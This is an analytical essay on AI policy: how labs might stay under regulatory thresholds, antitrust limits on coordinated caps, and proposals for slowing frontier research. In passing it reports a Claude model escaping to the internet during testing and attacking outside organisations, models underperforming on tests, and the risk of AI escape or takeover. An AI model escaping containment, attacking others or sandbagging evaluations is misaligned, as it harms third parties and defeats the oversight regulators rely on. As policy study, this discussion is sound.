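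An antitrust exemption alone would do little to protect the leading developers from competition, because it would let them slow down together without slowing anyone else, and companies outside the group could catch up. The leaders would gain much more if they also obtained rules that held back those companies, so Ferguson's objection to the combination has some force. But the American statutes so far put most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which spares most newcomers. A better test of the labs' motives would be whether they supported an exemption that expired after a fixed period, did not cover agreements on prices or customers, and came with no new burden on small developers.

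Senators tried to attach an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, Gold reported in September (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests two existing laws that Congress could build on.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that joint research ventures are judged under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government in advance are also liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would allow such restrictions when they respond to a specific danger, through a process that is transparent, temporary and open to review. A permanent cap just below 10^26 operations would presumably not qualify, because it would respond to no specific danger and have no end date.

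The other legal model is a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks without breaching antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information and assistance related to the risks of frontier models. This exemption would make it safer for one lab to warn another about a dangerous capability. It probably would not protect a promise to stop training, because such a promise is not information and is not clearly assistance.

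The antitrust agencies could give labs guidance without Congress. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, and have since opened a public inquiry into replacing them. Labs can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. Most experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed opposed a special exemption, but many thought such guidance would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the experts, so the survey is only a rough guide to professional opinion.

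Guidance would protect the labs only from the agencies that issued it. Customers could still sue, as the four subscribers have, and so could state attorneys general. Informal encouragement from the White House would protect the labs even less. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity, because only Congress could grant it.

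### Evidence that a cap would create

The measures that would make a cap last, such as commitments, advance notice, verification and penalties, are also the best evidence that it is illegal. Felstead points out that they would establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. The light-bulb cartel's table of fines, for example, helped it control its members but would also have given a prosecutor very strong evidence.

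Legal risk also makes an explicit agreement less stable. The lab in the earlier example earns $10 billion a year under a cap, $18 billion in the year it breaks the cap and $6 billion a year in a race. If each year under an agreement also exposes it to $1 billion in expected damages, its profit from holding back falls to $9 billion, and the discount factor it needs to keep to the cap rises from 0.67 to 0.75. At $4 billion in expected damages, it would earn no more under the agreement than in a race, so it would break the cap however patient it was.

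An agreement also gives each lab a new way to defect, by reporting the others. The Justice Department doesn't prosecute the first member of a criminal cartel to confess, and a company that cooperates can limit the damages it owes to the harm from its own sales, instead of triple the harm from every member's sales. Prosecutors might not bring criminal charges over a pause announced in public. But they would be more likely to pursue a secret understanding to avoid regulation, and each lab would have to worry that another would confess first.

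A purely tacit cap avoids most of these dangers, at least in the United States, but it also rules out the conversation that groups of four needed in the experiments. Labs that discussed a cap would risk a lawsuit, a risk the students did not face.

Only a legal requirement avoids this conflict completely. A statute could require every lab to disclose its training runs and stop at a given capability, and punish those that didn't, without the labs promising each other anything. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

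Without such a law, the safest signal a lab can send its rivals is a decision it will carry out regardless of what they do. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research is an example. If OpenAI introduced its own 14-day wait, that would ordinarily be lawful parallel conduct. But after the exchange in September, plaintiffs would surely argue that OpenAI was carrying out an agreement.

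## Would staying below thresholds defeat the regulation?

A tacit cap that survived competition and the courts might still do little for safety. Its effect would depend on the kind of cap and on what triggers the legal duties. The four main triggers available to lawmakers are a model's training compute, its score on tests of dangerous abilities, its release, and the size of the company that built it.

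| Kind of cap | Training compute | Measured capability | Release | Company size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Serves the law's purpose if compute tracks danger | Serves it if the tests cover the danger | No stronger model exists to release | A small company can still build a dangerous model |
| Release | Duties can still apply to the internal model | Duties apply only if the law covers internal models | Duties never begin for the internal model | A large company keeps its duties, but a small one can hold a strong model that earns nothing |
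| Reported | Defeats the law unless someone audits the count | Defeats the law unless someone else runs the tests | Hard to do, because customers can see a sale | Hard to do, because auditors check revenue |

California and New York mostly require developers to plan and report, not to build smaller models, so a genuine cap may reduce risk more than the laws require. If five labs could each build a model that would help an amateur make a biological weapon, and none does, nobody needs a safety framework for it. But if every lab stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, the states would learn little about models that might be nearly as dangerous as those above it. Whether that is a good trade depends on how well the threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

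### How well compute tracks danger

Training compute becomes a less reliable indicator of capability each year, because developers keep getting more out of the same number of operations. At the rate Epoch AI estimated, a lab that capped every training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations would, after two years, have a model that would have taken about 8 × 10^26 operations to train at the start.

To keep its threshold at the same level of capability, California would have to halve it every eight months. The threshold would reach the EU's 10^25 after about 27 months, and by then many more developers could afford to train models above it.

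The thresholds also don't count the computing power a model uses after training, when it can reason for longer before answering or try a problem many times and keep the best result. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2023 that using ten to a hundred times as much computing power on each answer could often replace a tenfold increase in training compute. That is too expensive for a popular chatbot, but someone who needs only one working cyberattack might pay for it.

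Distillation from a larger model weakens the measure further. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines try to address this by asking providers to count the operations they use to generate training data.

Compute is still useful for deciding which models to test, because an auditor can check the figure without judging what the model might do. Under Amodei's June proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. But a model could become dangerous while staying under the threshold, and then nobody outside the lab would have to test it.

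### Models that stay inside the lab

Under a release cap, any duty that begins with a sale never applies to the lab's strongest models, even though they can do harm without having any customers. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, notes that besides OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic had its own incident last summer, when a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

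The two incidents have become the first test of how far the EU's AI Act applies inside a lab. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office's first requests to leading developers covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

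Stanciuc cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that formal proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent the requests and is assessing the replies.

The legal dispute concerns two passages in the Act. One exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers conclude from this that the Commission has no authority over the incidents. The other requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

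Under the second passage, the Commission has a reasonable case if the company later sells the model. Its case is weaker if the company never intends to sell it, because the exemption then seems to apply in full. On the lawyers' reading, a lab could avoid the European duties for its strongest model by keeping it in-house, so the law would encourage release caps.

California's law covers internal models, but it normally requires risk summaries only every three months. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) worries about bills in Congress that rely on similar reports, because a lot could go wrong between two reports in 2027.

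### Why a developer might test weakly

The more a high score would cost a lab, the more tempting a reported cap becomes. In the earlier example, a four-week delay to a stronger model cost a lab with $50 billion in revenue about $380 million. Suppose the lab could avoid that delay by testing the model badly and reporting a level just under the threshold. California's maximum fine of $1 million would not deter it even if it were certain to get caught. The European maximum, $1.5 billion for this lab, would deter it if it saw more than a 25 percent chance of getting caught and paying the full fine.

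A lab may not have to lie, since its testers can stop early and accurately report the low score. Models can also underperform in tests, so even an honest developer may understate its model's capabilities.

Labs have commercial reasons to show that their models are strong, which limits the problem. A company that advertises the best coding model will struggle to convince a regulator that the model is poor at finding software flaws. This check is weaker for biological weapons, since few customers choose a chatbot for its knowledge of dangerous pathogens. Some labs have also reported alarming results against their own interests, as OpenAI did when it rated Astra "Critical".

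Regulators depend heavily on that kind of candour. California receives the developer's own account of its tests, without an independent audit. In Europe, providers also evaluate their own models, but the AI Office can run another evaluation or appoint independent experts to do so. The American government has its own classified benchmark, but developers submit their models voluntarily.

Westover (2026) points out in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that blocking models that look dangerous also gives developers less reason to run tests in which a model might misbehave, if they expect alarming results to lead to a block. The public may then underestimate what the best models can do.

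### How Volkswagen beat the test

Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions is the best-known example of a company defeating a rule based on tests. American regulators approved new cars largely on emission results from the manufacturers' own laboratories. In those tests, a car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's software detected the test and turned the exhaust cleaning fully on. On the road it turned much of the cleaning off, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

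The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned the tests that exposed this fraud because it hoped to show Europeans how clean American diesels were. In 2013, engineers from West Virginia University drove three diesel cars fitted with measuring equipment on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software, but California's regulators tested them again and found that they still emitted too much. In September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 diesel models, the company admitted cheating.

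Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in the United States in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Buybacks, repairs and compensation brought the total cost to more than €30 billion, and American courts sent two employees to prison.

Even costs that large had not deterred the company, presumably because the people responsible didn't expect anyone to find out. If they had put the chance of discovery at 1 percent, the expected cost of an eventual €30 billion bill would have been €300 million, or about €27 per car. A better exhaust system would probably have cost more.

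Outsiders could catch Volkswagen because they could test the same cars that customers drove. Researchers can test a released AI model in much the same way, but not one that stays inside the lab. Investigators also found software designed to recognise the emissions test, which was strong evidence of intent. A lab that merely stopped testing early would leave much less evidence. The EU responded to the scandal by adding emissions tests on real roads from 2017, so a car that did well in the laboratory test could still fail.

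### The regulator's tools and their costs

A law can use several triggers at once. If duties begin when a model exceeds any of a compute threshold, a capability score or a number of users, a lab has to stay under all three to avoid them. A lab that misreports one figure also risks contradicting another. But more triggers also cover more harmless models. If each of the three wrongly covered 5 percent of harmless models, independently of the others, together they would cover about 14 percent.

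In California, by contrast, a developer can avoid most duties by staying under either the compute threshold or the revenue threshold. This spares small companies but also makes the law easier to avoid.

The EU can designate a model below the compute threshold, so a lab that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 operations can't be sure of avoiding the duties. The Commission can consider a model's size, training data, test results and number of business users, and its panel of independent scientists can alert it to a risky model. But honest developers can't be sure of avoiding the duties either, and officials could use the power to favour one company over another. Officials also need information about models that developers don't have to report.

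Duties on internal use are the most direct answer to a release cap, but they are intrusive. A lab may produce hundreds of experimental versions of a model, and someone has to decide which ones the duties cover. Requiring a risk assessment for each would slow harmless research and probably overwhelm the regulator.

Outside testing addresses the reported cap, if the testers are skilled and have enough access. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project accepts that companies might make their models deliberately underperform when auditors measure how well the models can automate research, but it thinks auditors with access to the company's research could probably detect this. Access like METR's at Anthropic is voluntary, so a commenter on the proposal suggested giving auditors a statutory right of access, which bank examiners already have.

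In July, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bipartisan bill along these lines, covering frontier oversight, transparency, independent evaluation and reporting, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

Penalties for false statements make it riskier for a company to lie in a report than to disclose a bad result. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The same $1 million limit applies to these penalties. In the EU, a provider that gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its turnover. A company that runs a weak test and describes it accurately would be hard to penalize under either rule. Harsher penalties might also lead companies to publish less and have lawyers write what they do publish.

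Employees often know what a report leaves out. SB 53 gives special protection to staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which might not include an engineer who noticed that the company had undercounted its training compute. California's general whistleblower law may protect that engineer. Wider protection would put little burden on the public, though companies would worry about disgruntled staff leaking trade secrets. The AI Futures Project thinks whistleblower protections, interviews and harsh penalties might be enough to verify how a lab divides its computing power, although it would prefer auditors too.

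A threshold that is revised over time can keep up with better training methods, and it would be a poorer focal point for a tacit cap. But companies planning a training run a year ahead would reasonably object to the uncertainty, and each review would give them a chance to lobby for a higher threshold.

Legal liability has no capability threshold. In his November essay, which Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. A lab just below a tripwire would then still have a reason to test its model properly. However, courts act only after harm occurs, and no company could pay for the worst harms.

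Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would instead override state AI laws, create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Overriding state laws would spare developers from complying with several sets of rules. But if the federal law used a numerical threshold, it would also give developers one conspicuous number to stay below instead of several.

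### Three designs for slowing progress

Policymakers are now considering rules that would slow the leading labs, not just make them report. The main proposals would block models that reach capability thresholds, make labs wait before using new models for research, or limit the computing power they use for research.

| Design | What it restricts | Estimated delay | How a lab might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
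| Blocking at capability thresholds | Training or use of models that pose too much risk | Depends on each decision | Weak tests or a persuasive but mistaken safety argument |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Use of new models to improve later ones | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research | Upgrades too small to count, or disputes over when training ended |
| Cap of 15 percent on research compute | Share of computing power spent on making models more capable | About a year until the "intelligence explosion" | Relabelled research or hidden computers |

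The delays come from the AI Futures Project's models and refer to different milestones, so they aren't strictly comparable. The "intelligence explosion" is a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

Blocking would work somewhat like aircraft certification, a comparison Amodei made in June. In November he extended the idea from commercial releases to training and internal use, so limiting the capabilities of released models would no longer avoid it. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a confidential draft bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Nobody can measure forecast harm the way they can count operations, so a lab couldn't confidently stop just below the threshold, though it could argue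 that its model was below it.

The waiting period would apply only to significantly more capable models, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. At METR's rate of progress, a lab would be doing its research with models whose time horizons were about two-thirds as long as those of its newest models if the wait were 60 days, and just over half as long if it were 90.

Lifland's estimates of the delay generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If it covered only "significantly" better models, a lab could upgrade its research model in steps too small to trigger the rule. Someone would also have to decide when training ends, which readers of the AI Futures Project's similar proposal thought would be difficult.

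A waiting period helps against release caps because it limits what a lab gains by keeping its best model to itself. The AI Futures Project, which in August suggested a nine-month wait, expects that labs would often release models publicly before using them for research. The idea is spreading. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports on a California bill that would set "speed limits" on AI.

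The third design restricts what goes into research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each lab log everything its chips do, classify the work and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In their example, a lab spends 64 percent of its computing power on making models more capable, 19 percent on serving customers and 4 percent on other research, which includes safety. A cap on the first share would move much of it to the other two. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year, but warn that this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

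Leicht thinks limits of this kind look fairly easy to game. A lab could call its research "safety", or train its next model on what customers do with the current one. Larsen and Dean would count any work that makes models more capable, whatever its purpose, including customer use that feeds back into training. The AI Futures Project suggested in August that labs should publish the code and results of the safety research they have to do. A lab that used its required safety research for capability work would then fund discoveries its rivals could use for free.

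A lab could not escape the waiting period or the compute cap by limiting its models' capabilities, because neither rule depends on a capability level. Both rules still need to define which companies they cover, so a small developer could stay outside them. To evade either rule, a covered lab would have to hide computers or mislabel its work, and an auditor can check for those more easily than verify a claim that a model is safe.

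### The argument over safety cases

Westover explains why the AI Futures Project's researchers prefer limits on research over blocking. The target is "safety-case-based pacing", which requires a company to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and to stop development if it cannot.

Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let progress continue, so companies might carry on dangerously with official approval. Different companies might also be treated differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

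The approach could also take effect too late. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, even though the brakes may work less well than expected. A company's research can be dangerous before it produces a dangerous model, because its methods could be stolen and used elsewhere. A promise to stop later is also less convincing to other countries than slowing down now. As stopgaps, Westover suggests barring labs from using models less than six months old for AI research, or limiting research compute to 10 percent of its level at the end of 2026, or even to zero.

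The best reply comes from the AI Futures Project itself, which conceded in August that well-run safety cases would be better than a constant limit on research compute. A constant limit gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, but time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and the models can help with safety research. Under safety cases, a company also benefits from choosing a safer but more expensive design, whereas a compute cap applies equally to careful and careless labs.

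The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether anyone could run such a system well in the next year or two. The August proposal's example limit is roughly 1 percent existential risk per company per month. Three companies at that limit for 17 months would run a combined risk of about 40 percent. If assessors underestimated the monthly risk and it was actually 2 percent, the combined risk would be about 64 percent. Nobody has shown that assessors can tell 1 percent from 2, which supports Westover's doubts about relying on them now.

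Lifland accepts that disputes over blocking are unavoidable but still wants the government to have the power to block, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Leicht would combine limits on resources, safety standards and speed limits in sequence. That seems sensible if regulators can manage it, since a lab that evades one would still face the others.

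Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that under the AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown, chips and unused methods would pile up, so anyone who broke the agreement could advance extremely fast. Compute caps could create the same problem within one country. If a lab under a 15 percent cap went back to the 64 percent in Larsen and Dean's example, it would more than quadruple its research compute at once.

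In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) questions how much a regulator gains by cutting capability research. In Gan's model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. But the regulator in the model has to limit how long it delays each advance in capability, so the model barely tests whether a much slower pace would reduce the risk further.

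All three designs would need legal authority. The AI Futures Project wrote that the American government could already require labs to slow down, but one of its readers disagreed. The reader argued that no existing statute mentions limits on training runs or capabilities, and that the Defense Production Act exists to increase production, not limit it. The reader expected a new law to take four to six years to become an enforceable rule. The project's forecasters expect AI to automate software engineering between 2027 and 2030, so the rule would probably come too late.

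Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, and that officials had already held back AI models in 2026 without a new statute.
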